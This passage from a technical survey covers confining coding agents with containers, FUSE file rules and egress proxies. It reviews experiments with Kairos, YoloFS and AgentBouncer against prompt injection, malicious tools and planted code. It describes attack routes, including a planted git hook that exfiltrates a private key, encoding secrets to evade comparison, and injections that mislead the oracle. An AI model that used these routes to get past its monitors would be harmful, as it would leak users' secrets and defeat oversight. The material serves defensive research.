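Staging does not stop the agent from pushing its changes to GitHub before anyone has accepted them on the host. If `shop` is a public repository, the push publishes them immediately. Winninger's system is stricter and, like Docker's clone mode, requires the user to fetch the agent's commits by hand. The extra step is probably worthwhile for private code.

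Instead of refusing the post to an unknown host outright, *Tracekit Box* can hold the connection for up to two minutes so that a person on the host machine can approve it. It looks up the unknown host's name only after approval, to prevent a leak through DNS.

### What the agent can read, write and reach

Three sets summarise the configuration. R is the data the agent can read, W the files and other state it can write, and N the destinations it can send data to. For each secret *s*, C(*s*) is the set of destinations allowed to receive it. This set is empty for the password in `.env`, and contains the model provider and the `shop` repository for the private source code.

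The agent can leak *s* only if both conditions hold:

- *s* is in R.
- N contains a destination *d* that is outside C(*s*).

To leak the secret, the agent must obtain it and have somewhere to send it. Removing *s* from R or removing every forbidden destination from N is therefore enough to close the route. This assumes that the layers work as intended and that the agent has no covert channel. A kernel flaw could enlarge all three sets, so a potentially adversarial agent needs a microVM around the same file and network rules.

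Besides files, R includes data such as a password in the prompt, an environment variable or a tool's output. R can only grow during a session, but N can shrink at any time.

In the example, `.env` is outside R, so an error in the allowlist would not expose it. The source code has to be in R, so its secrecy depends on N alone. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes Boundary-Bench, a tool for testing coding agents under security restrictions. Its file rules restrict only writing, so agents can read files everywhere. Under its strictest policy, the main barrier against leaks is the proxy, which permits only 205 listed domains and the harness's own provider. That is suitable for a benchmark with no real secrets, but a developer's laptop needs a smaller R.

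#### Services that pass data on

The agent can reach more destinations than the allowlist contains. Let N\* contain every destination in N, plus every destination to which a service already in N\* can pass the agent's data. The leak condition applies to N\*, because a secret has leaked whichever machine sent it out.

A package mirror can enlarge N\* considerably. Go's public module proxy, for example, fetches code from whatever host a module's name specifies. The only remedy *Tracekit Box* offers is a smaller allowlist. The mirror in the example therefore serves a fixed set of packages and never fetches others on request.

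The largest extension comes from continuous integration (CI), the service that builds and tests code after a push. If CI tests every branch on a machine with open internet access, the agent's code can contact any host from there. N\* then includes the whole internet, even though the proxy allowed only a push to `shop`. The agent's code can also read any secrets available to the CI job.

The user should require approval before CI runs an agent's branch, or give CI its own egress rules and no secrets. The example workflow in *Tracekit Box* divides the work into three jobs. The first runs the agent in a microVM. The second runs the code the agent wrote but has no secrets. The third can write to the repository but runs no code from it.

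#### Programs that run the agent's files

W needs a similar extension. Let W\* contain everything in W, plus everything trusted programs change when they run or obey something in W\*. Suppose the user accepts the fix and runs the tests on the host. The agent's code then runs with the user's permissions, so W\* includes every file the user can change.

This also enlarges R and N, because the same code can read the user's SSH key and contact hosts that are not on the allowlist. Protecting hooks and editor settings blocks the routes that run code without the user noticing, but it cannot cover source files, because they are meant to be run. Zhao lists this as an open weakness of Aegis OS and recommends reviewing the changes or running later builds inside the sandbox. Using both is better, since reviewers miss things and sandboxed tests do not protect the people who eventually use the code.

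Some of W\* is outside the project. According to Docker, processes in its local sandboxes can write text to the host's clipboard, so the user could paste a command from the agent into a terminal. Docker advises checking the clipboard after running untrusted code. Its sandboxes also support environment files that can list commands to run on the host, and Docker shows the user these commands for approval before running them.

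### Removing one layer

In the table below, "no container" means the agent runs on the host under the user's own account. "No FUSE rules" means the container mounts the checkout directly and can write to it. "No network rules" means the container uses Docker's ordinary network with no firewall rule or proxy.

| Action | No container | No FUSE rules | No network rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Tests have the user's permissions | Tests can change the originals | Tests can contact any host |
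| Read the user's SSH key | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Read `.env` | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Edit a hook | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Delete the project | Originals lost | Originals lost | Originals remain |
| Install a package | Its code has the user's permissions | Its code can change the originals | Any package source works |
| Post to an unknown host | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
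| Upload to an allowed host | Any account or repository | Only `shop`, but `.env` can go too | Any account for which the agent has a key |
| Read another agent's workspace | Succeeds | Fails | Fails, unless the other agent serves it over the network |

Removing the container undoes nearly all the protection because the other layers depend on it. The agent can open the checkout without going through FUSE, and the firewall rule no longer applies because it matches traffic from the container's network. Running the agent under a separate account would restore part of the protection through ordinary file permissions and a firewall rule for that account.

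Zhao's experiments show the same dependence. Aegis OS blocked all 80 attacks, which were divided into eight groups of ten. Zhao repeated the attacks with one component switched off at a time. Without the operating-system sandbox, all 30 attacks succeeded in the three groups that covered writing outside the workspace, reading credentials and sending data out. Without credential masking, only attacks that read credentials succeeded. Zhao notes that this neat pattern is partly by design, because each group was written to test one component.

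The protections overlap most against leaks. The agent has to get past both FUSE and the network rules to send `.env` to an unknown host, and past both the container and the network rules to send the SSH key there. As long as the container works, only FUSE stops the agent from changing Git hooks or deleting project files, so one wrong line in the file rules is enough to lose the project. A backup that the agent cannot reach would add a second protection against deletion, and the user can check for changed hooks by comparing `.git/hooks` with a saved copy before the next commit.

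Zhao also tested a simpler sandbox that lets the agent write directly to the checkout, much like the case without FUSE rules. This sandbox protected git's hooks and the CI settings, but all ten destructive commands damaged the original files, and all four attempts to plant code in build files succeeded. Turning off the network changed neither result.

### A second agent

Agent B answers customers' e-mail and can send messages to any address. It has its own container, FUSE view and allowlist. If A can write something that B can read, so that A's W overlaps B's R, a secret in A's R can leave through B's N despite A's allowlist.

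A shared package cache creates this overlap. Through a file stored there, A can pass B source code, instructions, or a modified package that runs with B's access when B installs it. Separate caches prevent this but use more disk space and require repeated downloads. A shared cache is also safe if a trusted program fills it and both agents can only read it.

Docker gives each sandbox its own images and packages but lets sandboxes share a skills store, which it mounts read-only by default. Docker's *Security model* places every sandbox that uses the store in the same trust boundary, including those that can only read it. If the user changes the setting later, existing sandboxes keep their old mounts until the user recreates them.

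Version control creates less obvious links between agents. Git worktrees, a common way to give several agents separate directories, share one store of commits, so each agent can read what the others have committed. Separate clones avoid this on the host, but agents that can use the same GitHub repository can still exchange data through branches and comments, so they also need keys for different repositories.

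A shared proxy identity joins the agents without any shared file, because each then gets the other's allowlist and keys.

A second check inside the shared service can limit the damage from a mistake. When Zhao switched off the policy that separates organisations in Aegis OS, five of ten attempts to cross that boundary succeeded. The other five failed because the shared file store had its own check. Zhao then added a similar check to the message service.

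Two sessions of one agent can affect each other in the same way. Winninger's design includes a `MEMORY.md` file that records past failures so that the agent doesn't repeat them. If a prompt injection causes the agent to write the attacker's instructions to such a file, the agent can read them in its next session, when it may have different permissions. The user should review the file between sessions or start sensitive jobs without it.

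When agents A and B have to share something that both can read and write, it is safest to treat them as one agent with their combined R, W and N. So if B needs to send e-mail to anyone, A should not have access to private source code.

### Start-up checks

A configuration can look right and still have a gap, for example because the FUSE mount is missing or the container has joined a second network. Davidovich and colleagues test each sandbox before the agent starts. Direct probes check that forbidden operations fail, adversarial probes try common bypasses such as child processes and unusual ports, and other probes check that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, the agent never starts and a new sandbox replaces the faulty one.

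Checking that permitted operations work also prevents false reassurance from security tests. An early version of Aegis OS on Linux passed two groups of these tests because a mount had hidden every workspace, so the attacks had no files to reach. Zhao found the error only when running the Linux benchmark.

The script below follows the same approach for the `shop` agent. It is the container's entry point, and it runs as the agent's user.

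```
must_pass() { "$@" >/dev/null 2>&1 || { echo "Blocked: $*"; exit 1; }; }
must_fail() { ! "$@" >/dev/null 2>&1 || { echo "Open: $*"; exit 1; }; }

must_pass cat /workspace/README.md
must_fail cat /workspace/secrets/canary
must_pass touch /workspace/startup-probe
must_fail touch /workspace/.git/hooks/startup-probe
must_pass curl -fsm 5 https://packages.example.com/simple/
must_fail curl -fsm 5 https://example.org/
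must_fail curl -fsm 5 --noproxy '*' https://example.org/
must_fail getent hosts example.org
must_fail curl -sm 5 --noproxy '*' http://proxy-b:3128/

rm /workspace/startup-probe
exec "$@"
```

The last line starts the harness and runs only if every check gives the expected result. `secrets/canary` is a harmless file that the user creates for the test. The refused `cat`, `touch` and `curl` commands have matching ones that succeed, which shows that the refusals are not due to a missing program or mount.

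Before the container starts, the firewall rules, the proxy and the FUSE mount must all be ready, and the launcher should stop if any fails to start. The launcher must also run some checks on the host first. It should confirm that the canary exists and that `example.org` is reachable from the host, since otherwise the refusals could have another cause. It should also write a test file to the FUSE view as the agent's user and confirm that the file does not appear in the checkout.

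These checks cover only the state at start-up. The setup fails closed if the proxy or the FUSE daemon crashes later, but a new mount or network can open a gap without causing an error. The user should therefore restart the container and repeat the checks after adding either one.

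## Experiments on preventing and undoing harm

Start-up checks show only that a sandbox blocks the operations its user thought to test. Measuring how much harm it prevents requires experiments in which agents work on tasks and something goes wrong. Researchers published such experiments on three systems in autumn 2026. Kairos delays doubtful effects until it has more evidence, YoloFS keeps an agent's file changes reversible, and AgentBouncer evaluates individual system calls and web requests.

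### How Kairos encloses the agent

Hempel and colleagues designed Kairos to run unmodified coding agents in a microVM. Only three channels lead out of the microVM, one each for files, the network and the terminal.

An OverlayFS on the host stages the agent's changes to the user's working directory. A FUSE filesystem presents the merged view and VirtioFS shares it with the microVM, so a host process performs every file operation. The agent's installed tools and credentials are on the microVM's disk, which Kairos does not monitor.

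A firewall rule sends all outgoing traffic to a proxy. The proxy terminates TLS so it can read and hold each request. The proxy logs requests to the model provider but always lets them through. The user gives the agent a task and receives its answer through the terminal.

This design gives three guarantees:

- Every effect that leaves the microVM passes through the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
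- Nobody outside can observe an effect that the monitor refused.

The guarantees depend on the three channels being the only ways out, the model provider not helping the attacker, and the host and the monitor working correctly. Hempel and colleagues derived the guarantees from the design and did not test them by attacking the real boundary.

### Release, refuse or defer

Kairos still has to decide which effects to release. A monitor that can only allow or deny an effect has to decide immediately, when legitimate work and the first step of an attack may look the same. Kairos can also defer the decision, holding the effect while the agent continues.

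The decision depends on two labels. The trust label records whether a value came from a source that the user's policy declares trusted. The sensitivity label ranks data from public to critical, and the policy gives each destination a clearance, which is the highest level it may receive. Content that the policy does not mention counts as untrusted and public.

Kairos cannot follow a value through the model, so it compares what goes out with what came in. It keeps a set T of values from trusted sources, which normally includes those in the user's task, and a set S of sensitive values that the agent has read. For each effect *e*, it applies this rule:

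```
if an explicit rule forbids e:                          REFUSE
if every steering value of e matches a value in T
   and sensitivity(e) <= clearance(destination of e):   RELEASE
otherwise:                                              DEFER
```

Steering values, such as the recipient of an e-mail or the command to run, determine what an effect does. The text of the e-mail may be untrusted, since a summary of a web page has to contain words from that page. `sensitivity(e)` is the highest level of any value from S that appears in the effect. Kairos releases a request that sends public data to an address named in the task, but defers the same request if the address came from an e-mail.

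A steering value must equal a trusted value, ignoring capitalization and spaces, while a sensitive value counts wherever it appears in the effect. The two comparisons differ in strictness because overlooking a trusted value only causes a deferral, but overlooking a secret causes a leak. An agent can still get a secret past the comparison by encoding it. The sensitivity label can also be lost if the agent moves a file before reading it.

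After a deferral, a changed file stays in the writable layer, where the agent sees it as real. The proxy holds an upload and gives the agent a stand-in reply, but a GET request needs a decision before it leaves.

Later effects may build on a deferred effect, so Kairos holds them all as a group and commits or discards them together. OverlayFS provides only one writable layer, so the prototype can hold only one group at a time and must commit or discard it before deferring another effect.

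A person or a separate language model, which Hempel and colleagues call the oracle, decides whether to allow each deferred effect. The oracle sees the task, the policy, the agent's earlier actions and the origin of each value. Kairos describes origins in neutral terms, such as a file name, because a model tends to treat the label "untrusted" as a verdict. The oracle cannot override a refusal, and if it gives no readable answer, Kairos refuses the effect.

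### The planted hook

Hempel and colleagues illustrate deferral with the git hook that tries to send out Alice's private key. Alice's agent is setting up a repository using a web guide written by an attacker, Eve.

1. The agent writes the hook. Its commands come from an untrusted page, but no rule forbids hooks, so Kairos defers the write and keeps the file in the writable layer.
2. The agent continues with the task and makes a commit. Git runs the hook inside the microVM.
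3. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to Eve, and the policy refuses the request.
4. The oracle now has evidence of what the hook does and discards it. Alice's real working directory never contained it.

Under the decision rule, Kairos can refuse the request in step 3 only if an explicit rule forbids sending the key. Otherwise, it would defer the request.

The configuration for the `shop` project avoids the problem by refusing every change to hooks. That is simpler and safer for a job that needs no hooks, but it breaks projects whose normal set-up installs one. Deferral is useful for those projects, provided that the harm appears before the oracle has to judge the hook. If the task ends before the agent makes a commit, the oracle has to judge the hook before it has run. A hook that does harm only after its first run could also get through.

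### Kairos against prompt injection

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three benchmarks. One of them, *AgentDojo* (2024), contains 97 tasks in simulated applications such as banking, and 629 cases in which an attacker has placed instructions in content the agent reads. In the results below, GPT-4.1 served as both the agent and the oracle.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
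|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Repeating the user's task after untrusted content | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| Injection detector | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

Progent restricts the agent's tool calls with rules that a language model derives from the task. CaMeL turns the task into a fixed program and tracks where its data may go. CaMeL stops almost every attack but completes fewer than half of the tasks. Without attacks, Kairos's completion rate is 2.4 percentage points higher than the undefended agent's, a difference of about two tasks in a single run that is probably due to chance. Its gain under attack is easier to explain, because an undefended agent that follows an injection often abandons its task, while Kairos tells the agent that it refused an effect and that the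 rest of the task is still valid.

In runs without attacks, a strict version of Kairos, which refuses everything the normal version would defer, completed only 42.7% of the tasks. The difference between the two versions in how often attacks succeeded was no larger than chance would explain. The policy therefore provided the security, and deferral and the oracle allowed Kairos to complete tasks that the strict version could not. The oracle was needed for fairly few effects, because the policy alone released 83% of them in runs without attacks.

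*AgentDyn* (2026) has open-ended tasks in which the agent must change its plans as it learns more. With Kairos, attack success fell from 37.8% to 1.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 51.7% of tasks, compared with 53.3% undefended, but under attack, completion fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Later steps often needed the result of an effect that Kairos was holding. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, while those that continued past two or more kept only 62%. Deferrals also recur because each approval from the oracle covers only one effect, so the next use of the same untrusted value needs another decision.

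*AutoDojo* (2026) uses an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. This attacker succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence, 8.8% against Kairos and 7.7% against Progent. Most successful attacks on Kairos exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document. The oracle then treated the attacker's instructions in the document as the user's own. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, so an attacker that knew the policy and could study the oracle would probably do better.

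Hempel and colleagues took the undefended results for *AgentDyn* and *AutoDojo* from the benchmarks' own reports and did not rerun them, so differences of a few points mean little.

#### What the benchmarks left out

All three benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so Kairos has no real files or network requests to intercept. Hempel and colleagues replaced the real boundary with an adapter that turns each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. The percentages therefore measure how well Kairos's decision rule works, but not how well the microVM, the FUSE filesystem or the proxy resists attack.

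The adapter also made the decisions easier because the policy specified which argument of each tool named the destination and which tools were reversible. At the real boundary, the monitor observes only file operations and requests, so it would have to defer more effects and leave the oracle to determine their purpose. According to Hempel and colleagues, no existing benchmark builds an attack from steps that are each legitimate. The planted hook, the case that best justifies deferral, therefore remains untested.

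The agents were also old by the standards of late 2026. The main one was the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, and *AgentDyn* and *AutoDojo* used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On *AgentDojo*, Kairos reduced attack success from 28.3% to 1.3% for the newer open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B and from 32.3% to 2.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Stronger agents may resist more injections and need fewer approvals, but they are better at disguising data, and Kairos cannot detect disguised data by comparing values.

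### Committing a tool call or a command

Other systems also use transactions to delay effects. *Cordon* (2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. It makes reversible changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing actions in an outbox until it has checked the combined result. *Atomix* (2026) holds irreversible effects until a transaction commits. If the transaction fails, it tries to compensate for reversible effects it has already released. Hempel and colleagues point out that such systems work at the tool interface, so they miss what a script does outside the declared tools.

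Tether, a system by Sistla and colleagues which attaches sensitivity labels to files, runs each shell command in a disposable OverlayFS layer. It traces the command's system calls and holds its web requests at a proxy, which releases a request only if the policy permits everything the command has done so far. When the command ends, Tether applies its file changes to the host only if the policy accepts them, so it would have to accept or reject the planted hook before any commit ran it.

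Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on 344 malicious and 1,590 harmless sequences of actions from coding agents. Tether blocked every attack within its scope. It wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless sequences on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The scope excludes changes Tether cannot trace, such as those made through a database, although it can detect and block such access altogether. The scope also excludes attacks that break no rule about data or access, such as deliberately incorrect code.

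### YoloFS: staging by name

YoloFS, the kernel filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, lets a command run and then shows which files it changed. The agent's commands run with YoloFS as their root filesystem, so its rules and staging also cover files outside the project. YoloFS does not control the network.

YoloFS stages changes by keeping files' contents separate from their names. It saves new contents as numbered files in a store. A map in memory links each changed path to a staged file, to an original file or to nothing. A journal on disk records every change to the map.

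Zhong and colleagues give an example with six operations. At the start, directory `a` contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`.

| Operation | Change to the map | What the agent sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open `a/x` and empty it | `a/x` leads to staged file 1 | `a/x` (empty), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| 2. Write to `a/x` | None | `a/x` (new text), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| 3. Delete `a/y` | `a/y` leads to nothing | `a/x` (new text), `a/z` |
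| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` leads to staged file 1, `a/x` to nothing | `a/y` (new text), `a/z` |
| 5. Create directory `c` | `c` leads to staged directory 2 | `a/y` (new text), `a/z`, `c` (empty) |
| 6. Move `a` to `c/b` | `c/b` leads to the original `a`, `a` to nothing | `c/b/y` (new text), `c/b/z` |

`x`, `y` and `z` stay unchanged in the original directory throughout. The last operation moves a whole directory without copying any file. When the user reviews the session, YoloFS replays the journal and reports only the net result: `a` is now `c/b`, `x` is gone and `y` has changed. The user can then commit the changes, discard them or leave them staged.

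### Snapshots and questions during the run

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal. If a later command opens an already staged file for writing, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. The agent receives a list of the files that each command changed and can return to any snapshot. The abandoned changes stay in the journal, so the user can inspect them and the agent can restore them if returning was a mistake.

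Staging cannot undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS can also ask the user for permission during the run. Each path has one of five settings: allow, deny, read-only, ask about everything, or ask only about writing. A directory's setting covers its contents unless a more specific one applies. When a program tries something that requires permission, YoloFS suspends it and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can answer once or set a rule for later. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies the access.

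In the malicious build script example, the user would see a request to read the SSH key and could deny it. The agent would learn of the denied access and the script's other changes, return to the previous snapshot and choose another dependency. Zhong and colleagues present this as the intended use but did not include it in their test tasks.

### Hidden side effects and routine tasks

To test whether agents notice damage, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly does something destructive. For example, a code checker deletes source files, and an installer resets the configuration. In some tasks the cause is visible in a short script, while in others a chain of scripts or a compiled program hides it. The researchers did not tell the agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, to look for damage.

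With YoloFS, the original files survived in all 11 tasks. In eight, the agent noticed the damage in the list of changes and undid it. In one of these, it saw that a code checker had deleted two files, found this odd and returned to the snapshot. In the remaining three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the task. For example, it took it for normal behaviour when a deployment script copied the source code to a new directory and deleted the original.

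Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks and asked the user in the other. Codex asked each time whether it could run the command outside its sandbox. Zhong and colleagues counted these requests as neither successes nor failures, because they did not reveal the command's hidden effects.

The three accepted cases depend on the user's final review, which the experiment did not test with people. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. A large build changes thousands of files, so both the agent and the user would be more likely to overlook a harmful change.

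A second experiment tested whether this protection interferes with routine work, using 112 tasks that each involved a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. User interventions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task with YoloFS. Most of the reduction came from files inside the project, where YoloFS did not prompt the user because it could undo any change. For files outside the project, interventions fell only from 1.1 to 0.9 per task.

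Codex also needed 0.4 interventions per task and completed all the tasks, so YoloFS is not the only system that rarely asks questions. But YoloFS's questions are more useful because they name the file and the operation. The experiment did not test whether better questions lead users to better decisions, because the test program always allowed access.

### What should carry over to FUSE

The main finding is that an agent can often repair damage if it sees what changed and can undo it. This should also hold for a FUSE filesystem, because it depends on having the list of changes and the snapshots, whether the kernel or a daemon produces them. A FUSE daemon receives the same creations, renames and deletions, and it can keep a similar map and journal. It would need a signal from the harness at the end of each command, but YoloFS already relies on the harness to run commands through its own program.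 BranchFS already stages changes through FUSE and uses nested branches as snapshots. However, Zhong and colleagues found it much slower than YoloFS, and in their test on the Linux kernel's code, a bug stopped it after the first build.

The reduction in questions should carry over too, since a daemon can also wait for the user's decision, except on reads and writes that use kernel passthrough.

YoloFS covers every file the agent can reach, while a FUSE mount usually covers only the project, so the container has to protect everything else. YoloFS also recognises the agent's processes by their root filesystem and rejects their attempts to commit changes or set rules. A FUSE setup has to block those attempts another way. The YoloFS speed measurements do not apply to a FUSE setup, because each FUSE request has to pass through a daemon.

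### AgentBouncer: judging each system call

In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) test a defence that decides whether to allow each system call before the kernel carries it out, rather than staging or undoing changes. AgentBouncer runs outside the agent's development container, and seccomp sends it the calls that open files, start programs, connect to the network or manage processes. A refused call returns a permission error, and the rest of the tool can continue.

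System calls show only a connection's address and port, so AgentBouncer forces outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. The proxy submits each web request's method, URL and body for a decision. For other connections, AgentBouncer has only the host and port.

A typical coding task required about 28,000 decisions, far too many to send to a language model. A fixed profile of 60 rules allowed common operations, such as running system programs and reading shared libraries. Earlier decisions from the same task covered most of the rest. A language model, called the arbiter, made only about eight decisions per task.

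The arbiter checks whether an operation is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It refuses anything unsafe, however necessary it seems, and requires more certainty about safety when the need is unclear. Its input includes the user's task, the current command and the agent's stated reason for running it, but not tool output. This keeps injections in web pages and files from reaching the arbiter directly, though they can still influence the agent's stated reason.

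Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with real programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each goal reached the agent in four ways, which gave 340 attacks:

- an instruction added to the task description
- a tool that did something harmful in addition to its advertised job
- a malicious script already on the machine, which the task told the agent to run
- malicious code in the repository, which ran when the agent tested or imported the project

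The agent worked in containers with decoy files and simulated attacker servers, and the researchers checked whether the harm had actually occurred. The repository attacks closely resemble the malicious build script. All 85 succeeded against an unprotected agent, and 7.1% succeeded against AgentBouncer. The results for all 340 attacks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as both agent and arbiter, were as follows:

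| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules for commands | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Drift: checks commands against a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool: classifies each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel: ends processes after harmful events | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed profile, without the arbiter | 0.0% | 8.2% |
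| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |

AgentBouncer blocked at least one operation in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed as a result. Many programs can handle a refused operation. For example, `ls` shows a numeric user ID if it cannot look up the name.

AgentSentinel's result shows why a system has to decide whether to allow an action before the action takes effect. AgentSentinel ends a process only after detecting a harmful event, and in 24 attacks the damage was already complete by then. One of these attacks used a tool presented as a patch checker that also deleted a system file containing group passwords. AgentSentinel detected the deletion and ended the process, but only after the file was gone. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent finished its task.

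Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer involved steps that were not clearly harmful by themselves, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. Five others changed a shell start-up file, and the arbiter received the request to write to the file but not the content to be written. Two attacks succeeded because AgentBouncer had applied an earlier approval too broadly. Joos and Pradel add that the arbiter may miss code that causes harm only after the session, for example when a CI job runs it. Staging would help in such cases by letting the user review the change.

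The attacks used to test AgentBouncer were ordinary commands and scripts. None exploited the race condition that Wang and Zheng describe, in which a program changes a path in memory after a supervisor has approved it. The attacks also came from a fixed set and, unlike those in *AutoDojo*, did not adapt to the defense.

### Comparing the three sets of experiments

| | Kairos | YoloFS | AgentBouncer |
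|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm | Injected instructions | Commands with hidden side effects | Injected instructions, malicious tools and planted code |
| What the defence controlled | Simulated tool calls | Real file operations | Real system calls and web requests |
| Main measure | Whether the attacker's goal was achieved | Whether the files survived and who noticed the damage | Whether the harmful effect occurred |
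| Adaptive attacker | Yes, on one benchmark | No | No |

The attack success rates of 2.7% for Kairos and 10.6% for AgentBouncer do not show that Kairos is safer, because the tests differed. AgentBouncer's tests counted an attack as successful if it only read a sensitive file, while Kairos was tested on *AgentDojo*, where attackers had to complete a goal in a simulated application. AgentBouncer's tests also used real scripts, which were never run against Kairos's actual boundary.

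Kairos and AgentBouncer do agree that fixed rules alone stopped nearly all attacks but also most of the useful work, and that a language model recovered that work by judging the unclear cases. This result counts less against fixed Docker, FUSE and network rules written for a specific job, because Joos and Pradel wrote AgentBouncer's fixed profile for any task and so did not let the agent write to the repository at all. The rules for `shop` allow and stage such writes, and name the hosts the job needs. Joos and Pradel say that a fixed policy may be enough for tasks with a known pattern.

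None of the experiments tests a Docker container, a FUSE file policy and per-agent network rules together against attacks. Kairos's design is the closest, with a microVM in place of Docker, but the attacks in its tests went through the adapter. AgentBouncer used real containers and a proxy but controlled file access through system calls instead of FUSE. Zhao's attacks on Aegis OS reached a working sandbox and proxy, but the operating-system sandbox enforced the file limits.

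Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 newer combinations of model and harness under read-only mounts, a firewall rule for the agent's user account and a proxy with an allowlist. Their setup had no FUSE filesystem, and they say they measured how the restrictions affected performance, not security.

A direct test could run AgentBouncer's four kinds of attack against a configuration like the one for `shop`, then repeat them with one layer removed at a time. It would also need attacks that send data through permitted hosts, since the allowlist cannot block those by destination.

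## Experiments on the cost in speed and completed tasks

Confinement can slow an agent's programs and stop the agent from finishing its task. Researchers have measured both effects, but on different systems. None of the experiments below combines a Docker container, FUSE file rules and an egress proxy.

### Where FUSE loses time

Each FUSE request makes the kernel switch from the program to the daemon and back. For a write, the kernel also copies the data into the daemon's memory, and the daemon then passes it back to the kernel, which stores it in the backing file.

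*To FUSE or Not to FUSE* (Vangoor, Tarasov and Zadok, 2017) reports timings of these stages for 4 KB writes to a hard disk. An average write took 56.7 microseconds (millionths of a second). The daemon and the backing filesystem took 24.6 microseconds of that, and FUSE itself took 27.4 to create the request, queue and copy it, and process the reply.

When a program reads a large file from start to finish, the kernel fetches 128 KB at a time even if the program asks for less, which spreads this overhead over a lot of data. It cannot spread the overhead this way when a program works on many small files. In the 2017 tests, creating one small file took five requests: checking for the file, looking up its name, creating it, writing to it and closing it. Each request had to finish before the next could start. Installing packages and compiling code both create many small files, so coding agents often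 do the kind of work that FUSE slows most.

### The 2017 measurements

Vangoor and colleagues built a FUSE filesystem that passed every request unchanged to Ext4, a common Linux filesystem. They ran 45 workloads on Ext4 alone, on the FUSE filesystem in a basic configuration, and on the same filesystem with optimisations that included a daemon with several threads, larger requests and a cache that groups writes. The table gives some of the optimised results.

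| Workload | Change in throughput, hard disk | Change in throughput, SSD |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a large file in order, 4 KB at a time | +1.7% | −0.9% |
| Reading 4 KB pieces of a large file in random order | −10.0% | −39.8% |
| Creating 4 million small files | −81.0% | −83.3% |
| Deleting 4 million small files | −10.2% | −60.7% |
| Simulated web server | +6.2% | −17.3% |

FUSE often does worse on the SSD because the drive finishes its work sooner, so the delay FUSE adds is a larger part of the total. The optimisations sometimes made performance worse. When one thread read many small files from the SSD, throughput fell by 25% in the basic configuration and by 60% in the optimised one, because the daemon's threads had to coordinate.

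FUSE increased processor use by up to 31% relative to Ext4. *Performance and Resource Utilization of FUSE User-Space File Systems*, a longer 2019 account by Vangoor, Agarwal and colleagues, adds that individual file operations took up to four times as long.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The machines had four-core processors, 4 GB of memory and Linux 4.1. Storage has become faster since then, which increases FUSE's relative overhead, but the kernel can now avoid some of the work. The test filesystem also enforced no policy, so a daemon that checks rules and stages changes would do more work per request.

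### Passthrough and BranchFS

Passthrough removes most of FUSE's slowdown in reading and writing file contents by letting the kernel access a backing file without involving the daemon. Wang and Zheng measured this with BranchFS on Linux 6.17, reading a 50 MB file in 64 KB blocks. The native filesystem reached 8,800 MB/s, BranchFS without passthrough 1,655 MB/s and BranchFS with passthrough 7,236 MB/s. The native speed is higher than the test machine's SSD can deliver, so the data must have come mostly from memory. FUSE would slow the read less if the kernel had to fetch the file from disk.

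Passthrough does little to help the workload that lost 83% of its speed in 2017, because the daemon still handles every lookup, creation and deletion. Vangoor and colleagues proposed letting one request carry several operations, which would address that problem more directly.

BranchFS's own operations are fast. Creating a branch took between 292 and 317 microseconds, whether the project had 100 files or 10,000. Committing took 317 microseconds for 1 KB of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB. Wang and Zheng measured these times inside the daemon, so the figures exclude the time needed to start the command-line tool.

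Zhong and colleagues got much worse results from BranchFS. Operations on names and directories took more than 20 times as long as on the other filesystems they tested. Throughput fell by 85% when they wrote to a 1 GB file in 4 KB pieces, whereas Wang and Zheng had found BranchFS slightly faster than the native filesystem at writing.

Differences between the two tests probably explain much of this. In Wang and Zheng's test, the native filesystem had to carry out requests to force data onto the disk, which BranchFS ignores. Zhong and colleagues also used smaller pieces of data and Linux 6.8, which predates passthrough. Their build test is more relevant to a coding agent than either of these tests. Compiling the Linux kernel took 20 seconds on Ext4 and over two minutes longer on BranchFS.

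YoloFS, which runs inside the kernel, stayed within 2% of Ext4's speed when reading and writing. In a longer test, Zhong and colleagues repeatedly changed and rebuilt the Linux kernel. YoloFS matched Ext4 except for 3.5 extra seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files, and OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. Staging therefore doesn't have to be slow. BranchFS probably loses most of its time to requests between the kernel and the daemon, and perhaps some because its code is new.

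### When 1.9 milliseconds matters

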